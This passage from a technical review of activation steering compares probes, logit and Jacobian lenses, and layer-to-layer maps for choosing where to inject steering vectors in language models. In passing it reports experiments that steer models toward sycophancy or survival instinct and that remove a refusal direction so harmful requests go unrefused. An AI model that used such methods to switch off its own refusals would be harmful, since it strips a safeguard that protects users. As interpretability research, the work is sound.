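The trained probe, a logistic regression, was more than 93% accurate at every layer in every family. Accuracy therefore differed little between layers, and picking the layer with the highest accuracy was close to picking one at random. The paper describes steering at the probe's layer as having almost no effect. That is true for sequences, but steering at that layer gave 40% of the best effect for geography and 87% for arithmetic. Word transformations had only four prompts with the target answer and analogies had only three, too few for this comparison.

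Choosing the injection layer with the lens worked better than choosing it with the probe, but so did always injecting at the second-to-last layer. The lens improved on that rule only for arithmetic and geography, and the geography result depends on excluding the last layer, where lens accuracy was highest but steering achieved only 0.1% of the best effect. The paper's tables also give different sizes for some effects (at layer 24, the gain for sequences is 0.350 in one and 0.157 in another), so the ranking of layers is more reliable than the values.

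The paper also tried a tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer's activations before the final projection. It detected answers earlier than the logit lens but was a better guide to where to steer only for geography. Steering at the layer it picked achieved 47% of the best effect for sequences and 8% for analogies, and slightly lowered the target's probability for arithmetic. A small neural network predicted the next item in a sequence with 91% accuracy from layer 5, where the logit lens got nothing right. The more a method can extract, the less it distinguishes the layers where an injected answer reaches the output from those where it doesn't.

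### Words, behaviours and tasks

The disagreement between these two papers does not seem to come from their scoring, although the first scores whole passages of text and the second scores the probability of a single token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also injected a direction for "Paris" into prompts about London and let the models write freely. With the injection at layer 22, Gemma wrote that Big Ben was in the heart of Paris, but the same kind of injection at layer 13 left the text unchanged.

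Single-token measures can also favour middle layers, as a 2026 scan by Raj shows. Raj tested seven behaviours in four instruction-tuned models by measuring the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matched the behaviour. He first injected each layer's own mean difference at that layer, with multipliers of 1 and −1. He then tried multipliers from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.

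The best layers were 11–13 in Llama 2 7B, 12–16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13–15 in Mistral 7B, all of which have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28, they were 17–19. Within a model, the best layer varied little between behaviours. In Llama 2, it was 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five.

The Qwen result almost matches the emotion experiment, where anger, joy and sadness worked best at layers 17, 18 and 20. Qwen2.5-Omni's language model derives from Qwen2.5 and has the same number of layers. In Qwen2.5 models, at least, the best injection layer for a behaviour or an emotion seems to depend more on the model than on the concept. For factual answers, by contrast, the logit lens in Qwen2.5-7B was most accurate at layer 25 or 26 for all five families of prompts, and its accuracy correlated with the steering effect at 0.66 to 0.72 in the three families with enough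 examples.

A likely explanation is that some targets are fixed words and others are not. A direction for "Paris" can raise that token's score directly, even when few layers remain. In Raj's questions, the letter that matches sycophancy varies from one question to the next, so raising the score of one fixed token would not work. The injection must come early enough for later layers to combine the injected tendency with the question and produce the matching letter. But an answer injected in the middle of the model may not last, because later layers can retrieve the original answer from the words of the prompt.

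The second paper's test of refusal fits this account. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, removing the refusal direction worked from layer 8 onwards, although factual answers could not be steered at the middle layers of the models used to test them. Across the eight layers tested for refusal, the direction also tended to have a stronger steering effect where it better separated harmful from harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.945. None of these experiments varied the kind of target while holding the model, prompts and scaling fixed, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

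The size of the injected vectors may contribute to these results, but it cannot explain all of them. The experiments on factual answers appear to have injected mean differences at their raw size. If the differences between answers are small relative to the residual stream in the middle layers, the injections there may have been too weak. A test at equal relative strength could check this. But Raj's vectors also kept the average raw size for their layer, and middle layers still worked best. In the emotion experiment, the injected vector was the same fraction of the residual stream's norm at every layer, so growth in that norm does not explain why steering failed near the output.

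Function vectors work even earlier in some cases. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a function vector is the mean difference in last-token activations between 15 prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital, and 15 without demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best injection layer averaged about 5 for capitals and 14 for past tenses, but the answers did not appear in the logit lens until layers 30 and 24, respectively. In the base model, injection at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. The right token was among the logit lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of the prompts, at layer 32.

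Part of this gap comes from how it was measured. The paper's main comparison applied the lens to activations without steering. At the last layer the lens should roughly match the model's own prediction, so the low score means that the unsteered model rarely favoured the capital as its next token. Steering also counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next one. Finally, the lens was used to detect the answer rather than the task, which is what the vector represents. A probe trained to recognise which task a prompt demonstrates might succeed at the same early layers where the vector works.

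The result here also depends on the method used to read the activations. The paper's main tally has 10 model-task pairs where steering worked but the lens failed (a second tally has 14). In 5 of the 10, a small neural network trained on activations recovered the answer on new inputs. On the capitals task in base Llama, the network was most accurate at layer 2, close to the best layers for injection. On the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, it was most accurate at layer 38 of 42.

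Several of these experiments used some version of Llama 3.1 8B, which makes the effect of the target easier to see.

| What the direction represents | What the experimenters measured | Best injection layers of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (Bajwa and Poesio) | The model's judgment of a transcript | 6–10 |
| Seven behaviours (Raj) | Probability of a multiple-choice answer | 12–16 |
| A task (*Steerable but Not Decodable*) | Correct answer within a few tokens | About 5 (capitals) to 14 (past tense) |
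| A particular answer (*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*) | Probability of that token | Probably 25–31 |

The last range shows where lens accuracy peaked, not where steering was measured to be strongest. It is probably a fair guide to the best steering layers, since lens accuracy and steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.85 or higher in the three families tested. The first two rows both include sycophancy in the same instruction-tuned model, but their best layers do not overlap, so the best layer also depends on the choice of measure.

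### Speech models

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) found that agreement between the layers that read best and the layers that steer best ranged from none to fairly close. They studied three speech recognisers, each with 24 encoder layers, and trained probes to detect the speaker's sex, age and accent. To steer, they moved the activations for the speaker group with more transcription errors towards those of the group with fewer. They measured success as a fall in the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

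For speaker sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, with the probe most accurate at layer 13 and steering most effective at layer 12.

The near-zero correlation in Whisper is weak evidence that reading and steering are unrelated. The error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points before steering, and the statistically supported improvements were between 0.22 and 0.24 points. With so little room for improvement, random variation could easily have determined how the layers ranked, and a random ranking would not correlate with probe accuracy. HuBERT had more room for improvement, with a gap of 9.87 points between teenagers and speakers in their forties, but the statistically supported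 reduction was only 0.44 points.

Bourrel and colleagues selected these results after searching over many settings, and they did not run random-direction controls for the full set. They also steered the speaker's apparent gender but measured how well the model recognised words, which does not necessarily improve when a recording is made to seem female. In Wav2Vec2, one injection raised the share of male recordings that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to almost 100%, yet the error rate rose slightly.

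### What probe accuracy is worth

Probe accuracy is useful for ruling out layers but unreliable for choosing among the rest. If a probe does no better than chance at a layer, a mean difference computed there is unlikely to represent the concept. The moderate correlations in the emotion experiment could come entirely from the earliest layers, which were poor for both reading and steering. Among layers where accuracy is near its maximum, small differences in accuracy are almost useless for predicting which layer steers better.

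Injecting at the first layer where probe accuracy levels off, instead of at the peak, does not always work. It would have worked for emotion in Qwen, but in Gemma a probe classified the factual answers with over 93% accuracy from the first layer, many layers before steering had any effect. The logit lens was a better guide for those answers than for function vectors, where it did poorly because it can only find what already resembles an output token.

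Causal mediation does not require decoding activations. The experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much of the behaviour carries over. The researchers who introduced function vectors used this method to find the attention heads that carry a task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* applied it to whole layers, copying the residual stream between runs steered with vectors from different prompt templates. For easy tasks, such as forming plurals, the copy fully restored performance at some layers in most of the models. For reversing a word, it restored no performance at any layer in five of the six models.

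It is unclear how well activation patching predicts the best layer for injection. The paper reports that the layers with the most recovery are largely the best layers for steering, and places them at 12–18 in base Llama, but elsewhere it gives layers 2–8 as the best for steering across models. Patching also replaces the whole activation, while steering adds a single direction, so one could work at a layer where the other doesn't.

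The most dependable way to choose a layer is still to inject at many layers and measure the result. Past scans can narrow the search to layers somewhat before or after the middle of the model for a behaviour, and to the last quarter for a particular word. The results of a scan can also hold up on new examples of the same kind. In Raj's scan, the average gain across 109 combinations of layer and strength was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on questions kept back for testing.

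But the scan has to measure the kind of output the steering is meant to change. Raj also steered free-text answers, using layers and strengths chosen on multiple-choice questions, and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 4 for the behaviour. Sycophancy moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 2.77 with positive steering and 1.35 with negative. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the injection was meant to increase or reduce it.

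## How a direction changes from layer to layer

Own-layer steering needs a new direction at every layer. To transfer a direction from one layer to a later one, an experimenter has to decide what counts as the same direction at both. One candidate is the direction in which the later layer's activations change when the original direction is added at the earlier layer. Another is the direction used to read the same concept at each layer. These two candidates can have completely different effects, even in a two-dimensional space.

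### Pushes and probes

Take a layer $i$ and a later layer $j$, and add a small displacement $d$ to the residual stream at layer $i$. The layers in between process the altered stream, and by layer $j$ the change has become approximately

$$\Delta h_j \approx J d, \qquad J = \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_i}$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of those layers. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate at layer $j$ changes with one coordinate at layer $i$. The vector $Jd$ is the carried direction. Injecting it at layer $j$ should affect the later layers much as injecting $d$ at layer $i$ does.

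A probe needs a different rule because it scores activations instead of moving them. If its weights at layer $i$ are $w_i$, the matching weights $w_j$ must give $Jd$ the same score that $w_i$ gives $d$, whatever $d$ is:

$$w_j^{\top} J d = w_i^{\top} d \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_j = (J^{-1})^{\top} w_i$$

This works only if $J$ is invertible. Otherwise, the layers in between map some nonzero displacement to zero, and a probe that responds to that displacement has no exact counterpart at layer $j$.

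Suppose the stream has only two coordinates and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The layers in between add the first coordinate to the second and leave the first unchanged. The first might represent which answer the user prefers, and the second how strongly the model tends towards giving that answer. The model's behaviour depends only on the second coordinate at layer $j$.

The probe $(1, 0)$ measures the user's preference at layer $i$. By the rule above, its counterpart at layer $j$ is also $(1, 0)$, so the same probe works equally well at both layers. But adding $(1, 0)$ steers the model at layer $i$ and not at layer $j$. Adding it at layer $i$ produces a change of $(1, 1)$ at layer $j$, which raises the behaviour by 1. Adding it at layer $j$ doesn't change the behaviour, because the layers that turn the user's preference into agreement have already run.

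The carried direction, $(1, 1)$, does raise the behaviour by 1 at layer $j$. If two classes of examples differ by $(1, 0)$ at layer $i$, they differ by $(1, 1)$ at layer $j$, so an experimenter who took a new mean difference at each layer would find that each one steers at its own layer. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71. Even a fairly high cosine between layers therefore does not show that one layer's direction can replace the other's.

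Copying a direction can work better than carrying it, because carrying only reproduces the effect the direction had at its own layer. For example, $(1, 0)$ does nothing at layer $j$. Carried back to layer $i$, it becomes $J^{-1}(1, 0)^{\top} = (1, -1)^{\top}$, which arrives at layer $j$ as $(1, 0)$ and again does nothing. If the experimenter instead copies $(1, 0)$ to layer $i$ unchanged, it raises the behaviour by 1.

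### Why nearby layers nearly agree

Real Jacobians have thousands of rows, but the residual connection gives them a simple starting point. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, a paper from 2026, treats depth as a kind of time, in which each layer updates the stream by adding something to it. The Jacobian of a single layer is therefore the identity matrix plus a correction $A_l$, the derivative of what that layer adds. Across several layers these multiply:

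$$J = (I + A_j)(I + A_{j-1})\cdots(I + A_{i+1})$$

If the corrections are small, a displacement passes through one layer almost unchanged. Suppose each correction adds a vector 5% as long as the displacement it acts on. After ten layers, the change could reach 63% of the original length if the corrections reinforced each other, or roughly 16% if they were unrelated. Copying a direction to the next layer should therefore be safer than copying it across half the model.

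This is only a tendency, since a layer can respond strongly to particular directions. Even a small correction can matter a lot if the behaviour depends on it. In the two-coordinate example, the correction produces the whole steering effect at layer $i$.

The approximation also seems to improve closer to the output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Jacobian from a layer to the final layer aligns more closely with the identity in later layers. The logit lens treats this Jacobian as exactly the identity, which helps explain why it works better late in the model than early.

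### A different map for every token

The Jacobian between two layers depends on the prompt. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, uses weights that depend on the text, so it may carry a displacement to later tokens in one prompt but not in another. The slope of each neuron's response also depends on its input. Changing the prompt therefore changes the corrections $A_l$, which in turn changes the carried direction.

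Each pair of token positions also has its own Jacobian, because a change at one token can reach every later one. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that these matrices differ greatly in size. The largest mostly described how a token's activation affects the same position at the final layer, or involved a few positions with strong links to many others. The equation $\Delta h_j \approx Jd$, with a single matrix, describes only the change at the token that received the injection.

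Ostrow and colleagues measure how far the effect of a displacement $v$ depends on context. Let $G_c$ be the Jacobian from a token in context $c$ to the final layer, averaged over later tokens. They define context coherence as

$$\rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_c[G_c v]\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}$$

The coherence of $v$ is the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses. It is 1 if every context sends $v$ in the same direction, and 0 if the responses cancel out. One suggested example of a context that changes the processing is a prompt that declares today to be opposite day. If coherence is low, no single direction at another layer corresponds to $v$ across contexts, even if the experimenter computes each Jacobian accurately.

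### When the push is too large

The linear approximation holds only for small displacements, and effective steering may need large ones. Rescaling is one reason. Suppose an injection is at right angles to the stream and has $\alpha$ times its length. Once LayerNorm has rescaled the stream to a standard length, the component along the injected direction is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

as a fraction of that length. For a push of a tenth of the stream's norm this is almost exactly 0.1, as the linear picture predicts. For a push equal to the norm it is 0.71, and doubling that push raises it only to 0.89. Meanwhile everything else in the stream shrinks to 71% and then 45% of its former share, so a large injection also weakens the information that later layers need for the rest of the task.

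Large injections can also push neurons into a range where they respond differently. Deep Causal Transcoding, a method that *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses as a baseline, allows for this with a nonlinear model of how a displacement $\theta$ at a source layer changes a target layer:

$$\hat\Delta(\theta) = \sum_{m} \alpha_m\left(e^{\langle v_m, \theta\rangle} - 1\right)u_m$$

Each term detects one direction $v_m$ at the source and writes another, $u_m$, at the target. When $\theta$ is small, $e^x - 1$ is close to $x$ and the formula reduces to a matrix, like the Jacobian. When $\theta$ is large, the response to a positive push grows exponentially, while the response to a negative push levels off at $-\alpha_m$. A single matrix would predict equal and opposite effects from positive and negative pushes. This asymmetry could be one reason why the layers that raised sycophancy most in *Don't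 Blame The Preferences* were often not the ones that lowered it most.

There is no general rule for how small an injection must be for the change at a later layer to be proportional to it, but an experimenter can check by halving the injection and seeing whether that change halves too.

### Maps fitted to activations

An experimenter can avoid derivatives by running many texts through the model and fitting a matrix that predicts one set of activations from another. Sadeghi and Becker did this between models, but the same algebra applies between layers. They fitted a map $h_B \approx M_{A\to B}h_A + b$ from model $A$ to model $B$ on 12,800 neutral texts, and a separate map for the reverse direction. The two models' hidden states may differ in width, so the matrices may not have inverses.

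They used one rule for steering directions and another for probes:

$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

The forward map transfers a steering direction, and the offset $b$ cancels because the direction is the difference between two activations. For a probe, the reverse map reconstructs an activation of model $A$ from one of model $B$, and the original probe scores the reconstruction. The formula combines these two steps in one vector. If the map were exact and invertible, the formula would match the inverse-transpose rule for the Jacobian.

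Mixing up the rules lowered performance most in transfers involving Gemma. The table gives each transferred direction's performance as a fraction of the performance of the receiving model's own direction. For probes, chance performance counts as zero. Each cell gives two values, the first with LLaMA as the other model and the second with Qwen.

| What was carried | Rule | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
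|---|---|---|---|
| Probe into Gemma | Probe rule | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.86, 0.91 |
| Probe into Gemma | Steering rule | 0.10, 0.10 | −0.10, 0.17 |
| Mean difference out of Gemma | Steering rule | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.81 |
| Mean difference out of Gemma | Probe rule | −0.13, −0.03 | 0.05, 0.07 |

Using the wrong rule did much less harm between LLaMA and Qwen. The rules would be identical if the map were a rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. Sadeghi and Becker also fitted a rotation, which transferred probes about as well as the probe rule in 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, but they did not use it for steering.

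With the right rules, carried probes kept 81–91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance, while carried mean differences had 44–93% of its steering effect. Probes did better in 11 of the 12 combinations, partly because AUROC hardly falls when a nearly perfect probe gets somewhat worse. When Sadeghi and Becker instead measured the separation between the classes in standard deviations, the carried probes kept 65–79% and did better in 9 combinations. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much worse than the neutral ones, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

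A carried direction can steer a model without resembling the direction it replaces. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker think this is probably because most of the length of Gemma's mean difference has nothing to do with sentiment, and the carried directions agree with it only in the part related to sentiment.

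A map between two layers of one model would be easier to fit, because the activations have the same width and come from the same run. But the map would capture correlations between activations, which may differ from the effect of an injection. If earlier tokens influence the residual stream at both layers, the fitted map will include some of their effect on layer $j$ as if it came from layer $i$. Adding a vector at layer $i$ of the current token doesn't change those earlier tokens, so the map would predict the wrong displacement.

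### Carrying a direction with the Jacobian

The Jacobian avoids this problem because it describes the effect of a change. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, a study of interference between features in small language models, give a transport formula for moving a direction either way through the layers:

$$v_j = \begin{cases} J_{i\to j}\,v_i & \text{if } j \text{ is later than } i\\ J_{j\to i}^{+}\,v_i & \text{if } j \text{ is earlier than } i\end{cases}$$

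The symbol $^{+}$ denotes the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix. It gives the smallest displacement at the earlier layer whose image is as close as possible to $v_i$.

Moving a direction to an earlier layer is harder than moving it to a later one. If the layers in between shrink some component of a displacement a hundredfold, the pseudo-inverse enlarges that component a hundredfold to compensate. The result may be dominated by directions that have little effect on the later layer, or be so large that the linear approximation no longer holds. Rescaling it to a safe length leaves little of the intended push. The pseudo-inverse also drops any component that no displacement at the earlier layer can produce.

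Power Steering uses the Jacobian $J$ to find new directions instead of moving existing ones between layers. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand (2026) look for the unit vector $v$ at a source layer that maximizes $\lVert Jv\rVert$, the size of the change at a target layer. This vector is the top right singular vector of $J$. They find it by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying it by $J^{\top}J$ and rescaling it, which makes the component that most affects the target layer dominate.

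In the two-coordinate example, starting from $(1, 0)$, three multiplications give $(2, 1)$, $(5, 3)$ and $(13, 8)$. Scaled to length one, the last is $(0.85, 0.52)$, which is within 0.01 of the exact answer in each coordinate. Adding this vector raises the behaviour by 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.41 for a vector of length one, although the search used no information about the behaviour. The result is this close because the target layer has only one other coordinate. In a real model, the direction that moves the target layer most might instead change the formatting or garble the text.

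Finding several such vectors takes about as much computation as 15 forward passes per pair of layers, so mapping every pair in a model is practical. Ayyub and Strand compared the method with contrastive activation addition, the mean-difference method of Panickssery and colleagues, on seven evaluations of risky AI behaviour in Qwen3-14B. Power Steering had stronger effects on the tested behaviour and transferred better between evaluations. The comparison may somewhat favour Power Steering, because it produces several unlabelled candidates and someone can pick the most useful, while a mean difference gives only one.

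They also tested MELBO, which uses the model's actual response, instead of the linear approximation, to search for an injection of a given size that changes the target layer most. The two methods performed about equally when measured by the model's preference for its first answer token, but MELBO had a modest advantage in longer generated answers. The linear approximation evidently captured much of what mattered for steering in this model, but these results don't show that it accurately predicted the displacement at the target layer.

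### Averaging the Jacobian

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every layer, they average the Jacobian to the final layer over a thousand prompts, all token positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

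The J-lens reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_l$ and applying the model's usual final projection. Averaging is meant to remove how any one prompt uses a concept and leave the concept's general tendency to make the model say a word. The J-lens agrees closely with the logit lens in the last several layers, but in earlier layers it finds meaningful words that the logit lens misses. In roughly the first third of the model, even the J-lens gives mostly noise.

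Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction at layer $l$ for one word, made by carrying that word's output weights back through the transpose of the average Jacobian. The row can act as a probe, and it is also the direction in which a small push of a given length raises the word's score most, according to the average Jacobian. In the two-coordinate example, carrying the behaviour's readout, $(0, 1)$, back to layer $i$ gives $(1, 1)$, the best steering direction there. The same direction works for both reading and steering in this case because the probe detects the tendency to produce an output. The probe $(1, 0)$ instead detects a concept that later layers may or may not use.

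The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that these directions do steer. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of, say, a sport, then swapped the direction for its choice with the direction for another sport. The replacement reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They also split an ordinary concept vector (the average activation for one concept minus the average for others) into a part made from J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at equal size. Most of such a vector therefore seems to contribute little to getting the model to name a concept. The test is weaker evidence about steering a style or tendency that no single word captures.

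Ostrow and colleagues also show that the average Jacobian favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts and later tokens. A direction that strongly raises a word's score in half of all prompts and lowers it in the other half would nearly cancel out in the average, even though it steers the model on every prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to sort each layer's activations into eight clusters, average the Jacobian within each cluster and combine the results with learned weights.

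Each J-lens matrix maps a layer to the final layer, so none directly maps one middle layer to another. Multiplying the matrix for layer $i$ by the inverse of the matrix for layer $j$ would only approximate such a map, because the average of a product of Jacobians generally differs from the product of their averages. Averaging the Jacobian from layer 12 to layer 20 would be a better way to carry a direction between those layers.

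### One classifier for several layers

Another approach gives all the layers a shared set of coordinates. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, convert the activation at each layer $l$ to a shorter vector:

$$\tilde u^{(l)} = (1+\gamma^{(l)})\odot R\,\text{RMSNorm}(h^{(l)}) + \beta^{(l)}$$

RMSNorm rescales the activation. The matrix $R$ is the same for every layer, and only the scale $\gamma^{(l)}$ and the shift $\beta^{(l)}$, which act on each coordinate separately, depend on the layer. One small neural network, trained on examples from all the chosen layers, then scores $\tilde u^{(l)}$ for the concept. To steer, Li and colleagues inject the gradient of this score with respect to the original activation, so the direction varies with the layer and the current text.

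On multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, Steering Vector Fields raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy from 52.0% to 87.2%. Contrastive activation addition reached 61.9% at one layer and 64.3% at several. In Qwen3-14B, it reached 66.3% at one layer and 66.8% at several, while Steering Vector Fields reached 85.1%. Injecting separate mean differences at several layers was therefore only slightly better than injecting one at a single layer. On free-text answers from Llama 2, Steering Vector Fields received an overall rating of 2.86, compared with 2.30 for multi-layer contrastive activation addition, but a baseline trained on preferences scored 2.82.

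Some of the gain probably comes from letting the direction depend on the text. In a simpler test at layer 15 of Llama 2, Li and colleagues pushed each activation towards the average of its 64 nearest neighbours among activations from target replies. For two of three behaviours, this worked better than a fixed vector at the same injection size. Neither method affected the third, narcissism, but Steering Vector Fields raised its accuracy from 50.2% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues suspect that some concepts need coordinated injections at several layers, though Steering Vector Fields also uses a trained nonlinear classifier, which the simpler test lacked.

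Training aligns the layers so that one classifier can detect the concept at all of them, but it does not test whether an injection at one layer arrives at the next in the matching direction. In the two-coordinate example, the classifier could use only the first coordinate at both layers. Its gradient would then be $(1, 0)$ at both, and only the injection at layer $i$ would change the behaviour.

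## What happens when a direction is copied to another layer

An experimenter can add a direction at another layer unchanged, without first mapping it to that layer. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues did this in Llama 2 for several behaviours. They took the mean-difference vector from layer 13, where steering with a layer's own vector worked best or nearly best, and added it at earlier and later layers. The vector still shifted the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Its effect was larger at some earlier layers than at layer 13, but dropped steeply around layer 17.

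The paper concludes that the direction represents the behaviour generally, not just at one layer. Most of the support for this comes from copying the direction to the earlier layers, which is a weak test.

### Copying to an earlier layer

A direction found at layer 13 can steer the model when injected at layer 8, even if it means nothing at layer 8 and layers 9 to 12 don't use it. Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so much of the injected vector should still be there at layer 13, and the model can process it from then on as if it had just been added. Successful steering from layer 8 therefore shows that layers 9 to 12 don't erase the vector, but not that they represent the behaviour along the same direction.

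This does not explain why injecting the vector at some earlier layers had a larger effect. If the layers in between had passed the vector on unchanged, it would have been as large at layer 13, relative to the stream, as a vector injected there. Those layers must have responded to it, perhaps by amplifying it or by adding something else that pushed the model the same way.

The constant multiplier may have strengthened this response. If the residual stream's norm in Llama 2 grew by 4.5% per layer, the rate Heimersheim and Turner measured in GPT2-XL, the vector would be about 25% larger relative to the stream at layer 8 than at layer 13. An experimenter could isolate the contribution of the layers in between by injecting the vector at layer 8 and subtracting it at layer 13. Any remaining effect would come from how those layers processed it.

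The transfer ratio is a useful measure of copying. It is the effect of the copied direction at a layer divided by the effect of that layer's own direction there. Panickssery and colleagues do not calculate it, but they found that the effects of layers' own directions peaked at layer 13 and its neighbours. At earlier layers where the copied direction had a larger effect than at layer 13, it probably also had a larger effect than the layer's own direction, which would give a ratio above 1.

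A vector copied to an earlier layer may have an advantage over one computed there because it comes from a layer where the behaviour is already clear. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, examples of refusal and compliance suddenly formed separate clusters at layer 10, and examples of the other behaviours separated similarly about a third of the way up the model. A mean difference computed before that point may capture little of the behaviour. A vector from layer 13 can still work when injected at those earlier layers if enough of it lasts until the layers that use it.

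Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found a similar pattern with a sparse autoencoder. This network learns to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They steered Gemma-2-9B to answer from a passage in the prompt when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

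Zhang and colleagues took the direction of one of the most important features, found at layer 28, and added it at earlier layers, where it worked about as well as at layer 28. They also steered with the most similar feature from each of the other layers. The farther these features were from layer 28, the less they tended to resemble the original feature and the weaker their steering effect tended to be. The copied direction was tested for only one feature, and the result doesn't show whether it would also work at later layers.

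### Copying to a later layer

A vector copied unchanged to a later layer may fail to steer the model for several reasons, which predict different experimental results. The model may now represent the concept along a different direction, or the remaining layers may no longer use the concept. Panickssery and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the drop around layer 17, where the model may already have used the information for further processing. The vector may also be too small relative to the residual stream, which is larger at later layers.

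| Why the copied direction fails | Copied direction, pushed harder | The layer's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| The concept lies along a different direction | Little effect on the behaviour | Works |
| Later layers no longer use the concept | Little effect on the behaviour | Little effect |
| The push is too small | Works | Works if the push is large enough |

Even if the layer's own direction works, the model may no longer be using the original concept. In the two-coordinate example, the user's preference no longer matters at layer $j$, but a new mean difference computed there still steers the model because it includes the tendency that the preference produced. A probe along the old direction could help to separate these cases, since it should lose accuracy if the concept has moved and keep it if the original information is still there but unused.

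Several experiments that injected directions at the layers where they were found suggest that the model makes less use of such directions in late layers. In Llama 2, each layer's own vector also had less effect well beyond layer 13, even though Panickssery and colleagues kept the vectors at their natural size. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) measured how often a steered model refused malicious instructions. Steering with each layer's own direction worked best around layers 8 to 13 and less well before and after that range, both with ordinary mean differences and with the paper's sparse-feature method. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, each layer's own emotion directions had almost no effect in the last few layers of Qwen, although the injections were the same fraction of the stream's norm at every layer. Some directions do still work in late layers,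 as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* could steer Gemma towards a particular word at layer 22 of 26.

An injected direction may have little effect if later layers no longer use the tokens it is added to. The clearest evidence of this comes from a model that processes images as well as text. *Line of Sight* (2025) computed steering vectors from images of two classes and added them at the tokens that represent the image. Injections of the same size had less effect in deeper layers. The paper also set the residual stream at all the image tokens to zero, starting from different layers. Starting after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. By that point, the model seems to have moved the information it needed to other tokens, so a direction added at the image tokens would probably have little effect.

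That explanation fits the drop in Llama 2 less well. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the user's prompt, including the one from which the model predicts its answer. The residual stream at that token matters through the final layer because it determines the next word. The explanation would hold only if the later layers ignored the vector's direction while still using other information at the same token.

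### How the layer-13 experiment could mislead

Panickssery and colleagues copied vectors from only one layer, so their results can't show whether a vector's effect depends on the layer where it is injected or on how far that layer is from its source. If this model stops using the concept at layer 17, vectors from most layers should weaken there. If a vector instead stops working a few layers above its source, one from layer 18 should still work at layer 20. Testing vectors from every layer at every other layer could distinguish these explanations.

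The constant multiplier probably explains only part of the drop. If the residual stream grows by 4.5% per layer, the vector would be about 16% smaller relative to the stream at layer 17 than at layer 13. This would normally cause a gradual decline, but it could cause a steep one if steering only worked above some minimum strength, or if the stream in Llama 2 grew much faster around those layers. Repeating the experiment with the vector scaled to a fixed fraction of the stream's norm would show how much of the drop remains.

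Multiple-choice scoring could explain why the drop occurs at that depth. The model has to combine the injected tendency with the two options and then favour one letter. If it has selected the letter by around layer 17, a later injection cannot easily change it, even if the model still represents the behaviour in the same way. Injections at later layers might still affect free text, because a tendency can change tone and word choice without changing which option the model selects.

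The extraction method could also make directions from late layers look worse than they should when injected at the same layer. The vectors came from activations at the answer letter itself, after the choice had already appeared in the text. At that token, late layers mainly help predict what follows the letter, so their activations may be a poor source of a vector for producing the letter. A vector extracted one token earlier might still work at the same depth.

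Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that the token position a vector is taken from can matter a great deal. They steered three models towards particular topics, styles, refusals and nonsensical answers. Vectors from the last token of the prompt, just before the model replied, steered successfully 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors made by averaging activations over a reply that already contained the behaviour. Vectors from just before the answer also steered much better in a stricter comparison, which used relations such as opposites, where the model's task is over once it has produced the answer.

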